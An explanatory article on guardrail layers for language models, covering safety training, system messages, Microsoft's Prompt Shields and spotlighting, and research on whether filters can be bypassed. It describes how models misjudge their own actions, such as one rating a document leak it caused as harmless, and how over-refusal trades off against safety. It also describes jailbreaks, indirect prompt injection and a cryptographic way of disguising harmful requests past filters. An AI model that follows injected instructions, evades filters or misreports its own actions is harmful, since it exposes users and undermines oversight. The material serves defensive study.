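# Guardrail layers for generative AI: checks inside the language model and separate filters for attacks, harmful content and protected material

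## What are guardrail layers, and where do they sit around a language model?

In generative AI, a guardrail is any mechanism that checks or limits what goes into or comes out of a system while it runs. Companies that offer chatbots, coding assistants or AI agents usually run several at once. Some guardrails work through the AI model itself. Others are separate programs that each check the text going in or out for one kind of problem, such as attempts to manipulate the model, harmful material, or words or code copied from somebody else's work.

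The large language model in the middle is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, one fragment at a time. The developer's instructions, the user's question and an email that the user wants summarised all reach it as text. Training gives the model a tendency to treat them differently, but no hard barrier separates instructions from material the model is meant to work on, and attackers exploit that. The risk grows when the model is part of an agent, a system that lets the model use tools (a search engine, a database, an email account) and take several steps without waiting for the user.

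### Integrated checks and standalone filters

Developers build some restraint into a model before anyone uses it, through safety training that teaches it to refuse or redirect certain requests. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) lists the usual techniques: supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (training guided by people's preferences between answers), rewards based on written rules, and red-teaming (authorized testers attack the model so that its developer can fix the problems they find).

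The system message, which Microsoft also calls a metaprompt, takes effect later, when the model is in use. It contains standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's first message. In the interface Microsoft documents, a conversation is a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. A bank might use the system message to limit its assistant to questions about accounts and cards.

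Safety training and the system message are both integrated checks, meaning safeguards that work through the language model itself. They depend on how well the model handles the request, so a prompt that misleads the model also undermines these checks.

A standalone filter is a separate program that checks text before or after the language model processes it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes these filters as wrappers around the model, such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard, which sort prompts and answers into categories such as hate speech or self-harm. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that most production systems put a prompt filter before the main model and a response filter after it, with each filter requiring its own run of a guard model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing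 use of systems that combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors. It also finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate, so the popularity of these layers is weak evidence that they work.

A developer can tell which kind of guardrail has acted, though a user may not notice. A refusal from the model itself is ordinary generated text, usually an apology, whereas when a standalone filter blocks something, the surrounding software returns an error or a special code. Because the model can refuse on its own, a developer who turns the filters off can still get refusals.

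Most standalone filters are classifiers, which are models that sort an input into categories or give it a score, for example from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The filter acts on any input that scores above a set threshold. If a question about cleaning a hunting rifle scores 0.6, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 stops it, and one with a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful prompts but also stops more harmless ones. The share of harmless items that a filter wrongly flags is its false positive rate, which a developer can nearly always reduce by accepting more missed cases. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* reports that existing filters let harmful text through and also produce overcautious refusals.

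### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

A jailbreak, which Microsoft calls a user prompt attack, is a prompt in which a user tries to make a model break its rules. Those rules may come from safety training or from the system message, so the user may be trying to get dangerous information or just to make a bank's assistant talk about football.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a document, email, web page or tool result, and the model reads them while working for the user. The user is innocent and often the victim. Microsoft calls this a document attack or an indirect attack. In one of its examples, a document contains an instruction to announce on the company's blog that it has suffered a security breach. An assistant that can only summarise would at worst produce a strange summary, but an agent with access to the blog might publish the announcement.

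Like Microsoft, the US standards body NIST lists direct and indirect prompt injection separately in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The OECD summarises the taxonomy in its policy database.

### The four scanning points in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry is Microsoft's cloud platform for building and running AI applications. Two of its products, Azure AI Content Safety and Foundry Guardrails, overlap enough to confuse customers. In *What is the architectural relationship between Azure AI Content Safety*, Jonathan (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum how the two fit together. A moderator for the company replied that Azure AI Content Safety contains the classifiers, which developers can call directly and then decide how to use the results. Foundry Guardrails applies those classifiers automatically to everything that passes through a model or agent.

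Microsoft uses the word "guardrail" more narrowly than most people do, for a named collection of controls. Each control specifies a risk to detect, the points at which to scan for it and the action to take on finding it. Foundry has four such points, and a block has a different effect at each, as Microsoft explains:

- User input is the prompt that a person sends to a model or agent. If a blocking control detects a jailbreak here, the prompt never reaches the model.
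- A tool call is the action that an agent proposes to take, including the data it would send to the tool. A block prevents the call, and the agent does nothing more until the user writes again.
- A tool response is whatever the tool sends back, such as the text of a web page. A scan for indirect prompt injection at this point comes before the text enters the agent's memory. On a detection the agent stops immediately.
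- Output is the final answer to the user.

Checks on user input and output apply to both models and agents. Checks on tool calls and tool responses apply only to agents, and Microsoft's documentation marks both as preview features. Microsoft (2025) added these two checks in November 2025, when it extended the system from models to agents and dropped the older name "content filters", which still appears in the error codes.

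Other designs put the checks in similar places. OpenAI's guide for agent developers includes guardrails for input, output, and the arguments and results of tool calls. The Agent Control Specification, an open standard from Microsoft, defines a finer division of eight interception points, including the agent's startup and the moments just before and after each call to the model. An agent may call its model many times during one task, so scanning only the user's prompt and the final answer would miss everything in between.

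Checks at these points no longer rely on classifiers alone. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026) describes a policy engine underneath Guardrails that combines fixed rules, classifiers and judgments by language models. According to *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026), Guardrails with custom rules were still in private preview in late November.

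### The path of one request

Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot on a model in Foundry, with the filters on and set to block. When a customer types a question, the company's application sends the conversation to Microsoft as a list of messages, each labeled with its role.

The input classifiers run before the model. They check the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and for jailbreaks if the company has turned that check on. They can also check text that the application adds to the prompt, such as a hotel's web page, for indirect prompt injection, but Microsoft requires the developer to mark that text as a document with special tags.

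If a classifier finds something that the company's settings forbid, the request ends there. The application receives an HTTP 400 error, the standard web code for a faulty request, together with the code "content_filter". In the sample error in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the message reads "The response was filtered", which is misleading because the model has not produced a response. The travel company decides what the customer sees. Harmless requests can also trigger the error. In *Azure OpenAI API*, dw-eastwind (2026), a developer of a quotation system for industrial safety equipment, reported getting it for a routine product search.

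If the prompt passes, the model writes an answer, and the integrated checks operate at this stage. The model may decline because of its safety training, or steer the conversation back to travel because of the system message. The filters process a refusal like any other answer.

The output classifiers then check that answer. If it is clean, the application receives it with HTTP code 200, which means success, and a "finish reason", a short label for why the text ended. The label is "stop" if the model came to a natural end and "length" if it reached the size limit. If the filter removes the answer, the HTTP code is still 200, but the finish reason is "content_filter" and the text is normally missing. An application that checks only the HTTP code would mistake a filtered answer for a successful one, and Microsoft advises developers to check the finish reason every time.

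Some applications ask for several alternative answers. The filter checks each one separately, so two of three may arrive intact while the third carries the "content_filter" label. Other applications stream the answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes. The stream stops when the classifiers detect forbidden content, but the customer may already have read the beginning. During a filter outage, Microsoft lets requests through unfiltered.

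### Annotate or block

A developer can choose either to block text or to annotate it. Annotating lets the text through unchanged and returns the classifier's finding to the application as a label. For a jailbreak check, the label has two fields, "detected" and "filtered". In annotate mode, a suspicious prompt comes back with "detected" true and "filtered" false, and the model answers it as usual. In block mode, both are true and there is no answer. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, the label gives a severity level instead of "detected", so a developer can see that an answer contained mild violence even though the filter let it pass.

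Annotation protects users only if the application acts on the label. It also helps developers learn how a filter behaves. Microsoft suggests switching from block to annotate when a jailbreak check produces false alarms, so that the developer can log detections without blocking customers. Annotation also suits copied code. The label includes an example of a public repository containing the same code and the licence that applies, and the application can show both to the programmer. Annotation without blocking is available for models but not for agents.

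### Three filters, three questions

Microsoft's main filters fall into three groups, and each group settles a different question.

A prompt shield checks whether someone is trying to subvert the model, regardless of what they hope to gain. ("Prompt Shields", with capitals, is Microsoft's product.) A content-safety filter checks for material that is hateful, sexual, violent or encouraging of self-harm, whether or not anyone used a trick to obtain it. A protected-material filter checks whether the model's output matches known copyrighted text or published code, which can happen even when the output is harmless.

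Four invented requests to the travel company's chatbot show how the answers come apart:

- A customer tells the chatbot to forget its instructions and write a birthday poem for a grandmother. The prompt shield should flag this as an attempt to override the system message. The poem is harmless and new, so neither of the other filters has anything to find.
- Another customer asks, in plain words and with no attempt at trickery, for an abusive tirade against people of a particular religion. Only the content-safety filter should react.
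- A customer wants the full words of a current hit to sing on a coach trip, and the model reproduces them. The request is innocent and the song is clean. Only the protected-material filter has a reason to act, and only once the answer exists.
- A customer asks which documents a child needs to fly to Portugal. Nothing should trigger.

A single request can also trigger more than one filter, as a jailbreak seeking violent material should. But no filter can replace another. A company that used only its prompt shield would have no separate check against the tirade and would depend on the model to refuse it.

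What a filter checks for also largely determines where it belongs. Manipulation arrives with the input, copying shows up in the output, and harmful material can appear in either. UiPath (2026), an automation software company that offers Microsoft's filters to its customers, runs the check for user prompt attacks only before the model, the check for copied material only after it, and the check for harmful content at both points.

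| | Prompt shield | Content-safety filter | Protected-material filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The user's prompt; documents and tool responses from third parties | The prompt and the answer; for agents, also tool calls and tool responses | The model's answer |
| What it compares the text with | Known classes of manipulation | Definitions of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Known texts such as lyrics and articles; code in public GitHub repositories |
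| Form of the verdict | Yes or no | A severity level for each category | Yes or no; for code, also a source and its licence |
| Typical error | Flags an ordinary request as an attack | Flags harmless text on a sensitive subject, or misses subtle harm | Misses copied work that is not in its reference collection |

A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*, describes a false alarm from a prompt shield. In May 2025 a developer's application asked, in Polish, about the main types of capital relationships to consider when grouping borrowers for credit risk. Azure rejected the request with an HTTP 400 error, and the developer's log shows the failure on a fifth attempt. The developer attributes it to the jailbreak check. The application also fetched documents and added them to the prompt, so the trigger may have been in those documents rather than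 in the question.

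## Why not leave the checking to the model itself?

A large language model would have little trouble recognising a question about grouping borrowers as ordinary banking. The filters placed in front of such models are usually much smaller programs, and they are worse at working out what a text means. The model can also use the whole conversation, and it has to interpret the request anyway to answer it. These are good reasons to let the model do its own checking, and developers have worked hard to make models better at it.

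### Teaching a model to refuse

In ordinary refusal training, a developer collects requests and answers, labels them according to a set of safety rules, and trains the model on the labeled examples without giving it the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some of the failures of safety training to this method, because a model that has to infer a rule from examples needs a great many of them and may still get the rule's limits wrong. Another cause is that a model that answers immediately cannot reason through a borderline case.

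OpenAI's remedy, deliberative alignment, applies to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI starts with a model that has had no safety training. It puts the relevant part of its safety policy into the system message, collects the model's reasoning and answers for a set of prompts, and keeps the good ones. It then deletes the policy from the system messages and trains the model on the resulting examples, so that the model learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. In a last round of reinforcement learning, a second model with access to the policy scores the answers.

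In OpenAI's showcase example, a user scrambled a request for a payment method that the police could not trace. The model, o1, decoded the message, noted in its reasoning that the user was trying to trick it, reviewed the policy and refused. A filter that could not unscramble the text would have missed the request. OpenAI also reported that o1 refused more jailbreaks and fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, GPT-4o.

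A model trained to reason about a safety policy can still do what it could do before. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on the safety reasoning of seven stronger ones and found that the small models still gave some unsafe answers, often after sensible-looking reasoning. When the researchers drew eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe ones more than half the time, so whether the model refused was partly a matter of chance. The internal representations of the unsafe answers also resembled those of answers the model would have produced before the safety training. Choosing the answer with the least resemblance out of the eight cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. The largest of the small models had 14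 billion parameters, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the biggest commercial models.

### Ranking instructions by their source

Refusal training addresses the content of a request, but not whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict, which is the problem in indirect prompt injection. Developers therefore train models on an instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the system message, which carries OpenAI's own rules, ranks highest, followed by the developer, the user and the output of tools. If a developer sets up a maths tutor that must not give away answers and a student asks for one, the tutor should give only hints. If a web page contains a command, the model should treat it as part of the page's content.

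Training a model to put higher-ranked instructions first is difficult. The model may fail because an instruction was too complicated rather than because it misjudged which instruction ranks higher. A second model acting as judge may score a subtle conflict wrongly. A model can also score well by refusing nearly everything. To address these problems, OpenAI created a set of deliberately simple conflicts that a short program can grade. For example, a rule says to reply only "Yes" or "No", and a user then tries to get something else. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used the set to train GPT-5 Mini. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour on safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

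Retraining slightly lowered the model's win rate in chat against o1, from 0.71 to 0.66, and its preference score, from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI lists both results under the heading "No capability regressions".

Other groups report similar gains. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) describes training models to reason about which instruction takes priority, which lowered the success rate of attacks by up to 20 percentage points. But a model does not always follow a ranking it has learned. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that a model can still give too much weight to a user's request over the system message. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) also points out that only someone able to retrain the model can use this method. A company that rents its model from a vendor has to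 accept the hierarchy already trained into it, though spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that marks third-party text so that the model can tell it from instructions, may help.

### What a system message changes

The system message is the integrated check that any developer can write. Microsoft told customers in 2024 that even small changes to it can have a significant effect on safety. If a model refuses more harmful requests after a change, it can be unclear whether it has become better at recognising them or is just refusing more of everything.

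Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. They gave 13 models the same requests under system messages with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification, each at three levels of precision. For each condition they measured the share of unsafe requests that the model refused (H, for hits) and the share of safe requests that it refused (FA, for false alarms), and computed two numbers:

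d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

A model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones (d′) depended heavily on the choice of model but little on the system message, and most comparisons between types of message were not significant. The system message had a much larger effect on reluctance to refuse (c), which averaged 0.553 under messages that stressed answering and 0.302 under messages that stressed refusing. All 13 models shifted in the same direction. A model with a d′ of 2.3, a typical value in the study, would refuse about 72% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones at the higher c, compared with 80% and 7% at the lower c. More precise wording didn't reliably improve d′. A stern system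 message therefore works much like lowering a filter's threshold. The evidence is thinner for the most capable models, since the researchers tested three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

### Asking the model to judge its own answer

A developer can also ask the model to check whether a request or an answer is acceptable. *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (2024) offers some early support for this idea, showing a case in which GPT-3.5 complied with a jailbreak prompt but correctly identified the harmful request in it when asked separately.

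Checking separately matters because models can be more lenient towards actions they have just taken. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports this bias in tests where ten models rated the risk or correctness of actions, either in a new conversation or straight after taking the action themselves. In a coding test, ratings from a new conversation distinguished working from broken code almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.89 when the model rated its code in the same reply that produced it. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that had followed a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself.

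Giving the model more room to reason did not reliably help. Telling it that it had written the code did little to worsen its checking, so the problem was the conversation's structure. The model was continuing a text in which it had already committed to an answer. Developers can fix this by running the check as a separate call with a clean context, but that is close to building a standalone filter that uses the same model.

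### Why vendors add separate filters

*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes IBM's guardrail system, makes the most direct case for separating the checks from the model. It argues that a model with built-in checks is in effect marking its own work, that customers cannot easily adapt those checks, and that the results are inconsistent and hard to interpret. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI give overlapping reasons, though some are stronger than others.

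One reason to use a separate filter is that it can be repaired quickly. When somebody publishes a new jailbreak, the vendor can change the filter and leave the model alone. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that this is much cheaper than retraining the model, especially once it is in use. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, so new examples can be produced quickly when the list changes. The advantage is only relative, because an ordinary classifier also needs retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that avoid this by reading the policy each time they check something.

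A separate filter can also serve many models, so a company that switches models can keep its rules. OneShield, for example, runs independently of the model it guards, and IBM has used it across the models on its internal platform since late 2023. However, a filter made for every model is not tuned to the weaknesses of any particular one.

Customers also have their own policies. OneShield separates detection from the decision about what to do. Small detectors each check for one thing, and a policy manager combines their results, so a customer can allow people's names and mildly rude language but block a name that appears next to any hateful content. OneShield can also apply European privacy rules in one place and Californian rules in another. OpenAI gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating, which no general safety filter would check for. A system message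 could contain the same policy, but Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that this would mostly change how often the model refuses. OpenAI also found that a model working from a written policy can still do worse than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples.

Separate filters also make it easier to keep records. Microsoft gives customers counts of what its filters blocked, by category and severity, and a way to spot users who repeatedly send harmful requests. The model's own refusals are harder to count because someone has to interpret the text first. In InstructLab, an open-source project that lets volunteers contribute training data, OneShield checked more than 1,200 contributions and flagged possible violations for a team of about ten people, who confirmed problems in 8.25% of them. These records help find false alarms, but they don't include harmful items that the filter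 missed.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields check text before the model processes it, so a blocked text can't alter the model's behaviour. A check inside the model can't offer this protection, because the model must process a text to assess it. Prompt Shields only protect against attacks they detect.

### Do filters and models fail on different inputs?

These reasons would matter little if the filter missed the same attacks as the model. The best evidence that a filter can catch attacks the model misses comes from Anthropic, which generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without its classifiers. The share of prompts that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them, so about 95% of the attacks that beat the model alone failed once the classifiers were added. Anthropic generated both the attacks and the classifiers' training examples, which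 may have inflated the result, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

Other research suggests that separate filters may be less independent of the models they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they agree on the wrong answer more often if they share a developer or base architecture. Many filters are related to generative models in this way. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from its gpt-oss models, and Google built its ShieldGemma filter on Gemma 2. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Using a filter from another company helps only partly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares 15 models from five families and concludes that mixing families lowers the correlation between their errors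 but doesn't remove the shared blind spot.

These three studies compared models on general questions or fixed claims. None tested guardrails against attackers, so it is uncertain how far the finding carries over. But it does mean that nobody should multiply two failure rates as if the failures were independent, especially in a system with several layers.

A filter that works very differently from the model can avoid the model's mistakes, but it may be worse at interpreting text. OneShield's self-harm detector is a small classifier trained partly on Reddit posts. On the questions and background texts that volunteers sent to InstructLab, it caught every real case and wrongly flagged well under 1% of the harmless ones. But real cases were so rare that about two in three of its flags were false alarms, and a person had to sort them out. OpenAI deals with this by using small, fast classifiers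 to pick out content on sensitive subjects such as biology, then passing that content to a larger reasoning model. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

### What cryptographers have proved

A filter is weaker than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models no such filter can work. A revised version appeared as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

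In this set-up, the filter runs much faster than the model. This is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would be slow and expensive, and someone would have to make sure that it was safe too. The filter's makers can send the model as many test prompts as they like, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. The filter also has to let through nearly all harmless prompts, which are highly varied, so it can't simply block everything.

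The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message so that anyone can recover it after a certain amount of computation, but nobody can do so much sooner. The version in the paper dates from 1996. Its maker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. To solve the puzzle, a computer squares r, keeps the remainder after division by n, squares that, and so on, t times over. The solution is

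r^(2^t) mod n

The squarings have to happen one after another, so extra computers don't help. Whoever knows p and q can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Suppose p is 3, q is 11, r is 2 and t is 10. An outsider squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2^10, which is 1,024, by 20, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, outsiders have no known way to find the shortcut. Cryptographers have relied for decades on the assumption that no practical way exists, but a large quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle. Other versions are based on problems that may withstand one.

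The researchers then describe a way to lock a harmful request in such a puzzle and make the puzzle look like random noise. Language models use random numbers to vary their wording, and an attacker can use the disguised puzzle in place of those numbers to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The model in the proof recovers the puzzle from the prompt, has enough time to solve it, and carries out the request. The filter doesn't have enough time, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the puzzle from random noise.

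The filter must therefore treat the two kinds of prompt almost identically. If it passes 99% of harmless prompts, it also passes about 99% of harmful ones, and a stricter threshold would block both at the same rate, so some harmful prompts are bound to get through.

The theorem does not show how much this matters in practice. It proves that models with this weakness exist by constructing one, and the 2025 version acknowledges that the constructed model may behave in a contrived way. The proof does not give the share of real attacks that take this form, or show that a particular commercial model would respond to one. An ordinary user would almost never trigger the harmful behaviour by accident. Quanta Magazine's headline goes further than the theorem. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting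 a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had once looked purely theoretical. They also argue that a filter imposed from outside, for instance by a regulator, ought to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough.

A second theorem covers filters on the model's output and holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. But it applies where harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of customer. The researchers accept that an output filter is easy to build when harmful text is easy to identify.

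In a small experiment with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, about 34% got past Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past ShieldGemma. When the same filter then checked the resulting answers, it let most of them through too, although some may have been harmless. When the prompts were disguised so that they took some effort to read, 66% to 88% passed Llama Guard. These results fit the theory, but the filters were small ones that anyone can download, and one dated from 2024.

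Fairoze and colleagues took the idea further in 2025 and obtained forbidden answers from commercial chatbots including Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Quanta describes this as a defeat for filters, but Ball and colleagues say the defeated safeguards were built into the models. If they are right, the attack counts as much against integrated checks as against separate filters.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a practical counterpart to the theorem by giving filters more and more attempts to find a safe answer. For every model, the rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero. However, they used keywords to identify harmful answers, so the measured rate could have levelled off only because harmless answers contain the same words.

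### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders of filters don't usually claim that they stop every attack. Anthropic says its classifiers may not stop every universal jailbreak, but argues that the remaining ones take far more effort to find. In a public test in February 2025, 339 people who had passed at least the first of eight questions spent a total of roughly 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak the system. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the week, one of them with a clear universal jailbreak.

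For the cryptographer this confirms that a hole exists, but the company cares that most attackers will not spend that long and that real attackers would have had a harder time than the participants. Anthropic gave the participants an automatic grader that showed whether an answer was good enough, and it left the classifiers unchanged all week. Outside a test, it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the filter and fix a weakness once it found one.

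This seems a fair reply to the theorem, which does not cover how much effort an attack takes. It is less convincing when one person finds an attack and many people copy it, since only the first has to do the work. The defence then depends on the vendor noticing the attack and repairing the filter faster than the method spreads.

### Integrated checks, separate filters, or both

Ball and colleagues come closest to prioritising checks inside the model. They conclude that safety needs access to a model's internals and at least as much computing power as the model's abilities receive. No vendor discussed here devotes nearly that much to safety. Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model, and OpenAI's 16% was a peak. Dutt and colleagues likewise suggest changing what the model can represent or how it reasons, instead of relying on stronger filters around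 it. Linear probes, very small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, fall between integrated checks and separate filters. The theorem about outside filters does not cover them because they use the model's internals.

IBM puts separate filters first, as does *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, which is about chatbots whose builders can't retrain the model. Such builders need separate filters partly because everything they control, apart from the system message, is outside the model.

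Companies that train models and sell access to them want both checks inside the model and separate filters. OpenAI trains its models to respond safely, then adds further layers to catch what gets through, an approach it calls defence in depth. Anthropic recommends using its classifiers alongside other defences. Microsoft offers the system message as an addition to its filters, and customers may have to use both to be covered by its promise to defend them against copyright claims. The present evidence best supports using both, mainly because Anthropic's classifiers stopped many attacks that had got past the model. A model that reasons can also catch disguised requests that a small filter cannot decode.

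## How do prompt shields detect attacks on the model?

A prompt shield has to recognise attempts to control a language model. These can be about anything, so a text's subject is a poor clue. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's model card for a prompt shield that anyone can download, defines a text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, even if the request is harmless and the attempt has no chance of working.

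### Telling instructions from data

A content-safety filter can catch a lot of harmful content by learning to recognize threats and slurs. Wording is less useful to a prompt shield, because the same sentence can be legitimate from one author and an attack from another. Amazon's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a system message that tells the model it is a banking assistant. A user who tells the model it is some other kind of expert is writing the same kind of sentence. Amazon therefore asks developers to put tags around the user's text, so that the filter ignores the developer's own instructions. With two of Amazon's commands for calling a model, the filter does not check untagged text for prompt attacks.

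Attacks in documents are even harder to detect, because harmless documents can also contain instructions. For example, a colleague's email may ask the reader to forward the minutes. Whether such a sentence is an attack depends on whom it addresses and whether the user would want it carried out, and the model cannot reliably determine either. Microsoft (2025) attributes this weakness to the training that makes models useful, in which developers teach them to follow instructions in plain language.

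The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions by accident. Meta dropped the label from version 2 because the category was too broad to be useful, and the filter now looks only for explicit, known attack patterns. It should therefore not flag the colleague's email, but it also leaves out malicious instructions worded like that email.

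### Microsoft's two detectors

Microsoft's product began as a single detector called Jailbreak Risk Detection. In a March 2024 blog post, Microsoft renamed it Prompt Shields and announced a second detector, for indirect attacks (Zarfati, 2024).

One detector checks user prompts, where the attacker is the person typing. Microsoft lists four classes of attack for it: attempts to change the system's rules, mock conversations placed inside a single message, role-play that gives the model a persona without limits, and codes or ciphers used to get around the rules. Each class describes a technique, regardless of what the user hopes to obtain. Some of the definitions are broad. Role-play, for instance, includes treating the model as if it had emotions or opinions, which many people do without hostile intent.

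The detector for documents looks for instructions from a third party, in text that reaches the model with the user's prompt or, for agents, in a tool response. Its list contains the same four techniques and adds six classes that describe what the attacker wants:

- falsifying, hiding or pushing particular information;
- gaining access to systems or extra privileges;
- stealing, deleting or altering data;
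- making the model unusable or blocking one of its abilities;
- defrauding the user;
- spreading malware.

An instruction's aim is a reasonable clue to whether it is an attack. An instruction to delete files is suspicious in a hotel's web page, even though a user might want an agent to do that.

Both detectors return yes or no. Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source tools for working with guardrails, says in *Azure Prompt Shields* that the service gives one answer for the user's prompt and one for each document, without a score. Customers therefore can't adjust the threshold, but they can reduce false alarms by exempting trusted sources from the document scan. Microsoft also suggests reviewing which subtypes of attack trigger false alarms, although the label in its documentation doesn't name a subtype.

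Prompt Shields detects attacks with a classifier that Microsoft trained on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating. The company describes the classifier as probabilistic, because it lowers the chance of a successful attack without ruling one out, and calls guaranteed detection of indirect injection an open research problem. Microsoft's marketing piece *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* makes the bolder claim that the product's "contextual awareness" leads to fewer false positives, but gives no figures.

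Microsoft has also started looking for these attacks before they reach an AI system. In a notice to customers, Microsoft (2026) announced that its email security product, Defender for Office 365, would detect messages containing instructions aimed at AI assistants and quarantine those detected with the most confidence. The feature was on by default from early July for customers with higher-priced plans.

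### Spotlighting

Microsoft also sells a different kind of defence, Spotlighting, under the Prompt Shields name. It changes how a document looks to the model, so that the model treats the contents as less trusted.

Suppose the travel company's chatbot fetches a hotel's web page. With spotlighting on, Foundry rewrites the page in base-64, a standard code that represents any data with a small set of ordinary characters. The word "hotel" becomes "aG90ZWw=". As Microsoft describes the technique, the system message tells the model that the document is in base-64 and that it should decode the text but not let anything in it change the model's instructions. The model then decodes the page and answers the customer's question. Anyone can decode base-64, but the encoding makes every line of the page look different from the system message and the customer's question, which are in plain text.

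Microsoft's researchers also devised two milder versions. One puts a random marker before and after the document, and the other puts a special character between all its words. The three versions differ in how easy they are to set up, how well they prevent injections and how much they interfere with the model's task.

Base-64 encoding uses four characters for every three bytes, so an English document grows by a third. The number of tokens, the fragments of text by which vendors charge, usually grows by more, because a common word is often a single token while its encoded form takes several. Microsoft doesn't charge separately for spotlighting but warns that the extra tokens can raise the total bill and push large documents over the input limit. The model also sometimes mentions in its answer that the document was in base-64, which is likely to confuse users. Microsoft suggests telling the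 model not to mention encodings, or turning spotlighting off. The feature is in preview, works through only one of Microsoft's interfaces for calling models and is off by default.

Spotlighting relies on the model to notice the marking and act on it. It doesn't examine the document for attacks or return a verdict, so it is an integrated check, though it is sold beside a standalone filter. Microsoft describes it inconsistently. In its 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft lists spotlighting under prevention and Prompt Shields under detection, and Zarfati introduced spotlighting as a prompt engineering technique. But in the post announcing the public preview, Microsoft says it helps developers detect malicious instructions, and shows a sample response listing findings and risk levels. Mozilla.ai likewise calls the research on spotlighting the basis of the document detector. The documentation,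 which describes only the re-encoding, is the better guide to what a customer gets by switching the feature on.

In research from March 2024, spotlighting cut the success rate of indirect injections on OpenAI's GPT models from over 50% to below 2% without harming the models' work. Microsoft was still quoting these figures when it announced the preview. They are now mostly of historical interest, because the models tested are several generations old and today's models have had much more training in which instructions to follow. Later testing also gives reason to discount such results. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that defences which had looked good against fixed attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them (noted in Liu, 2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On*).

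### Designs from Meta, Google and Amazon

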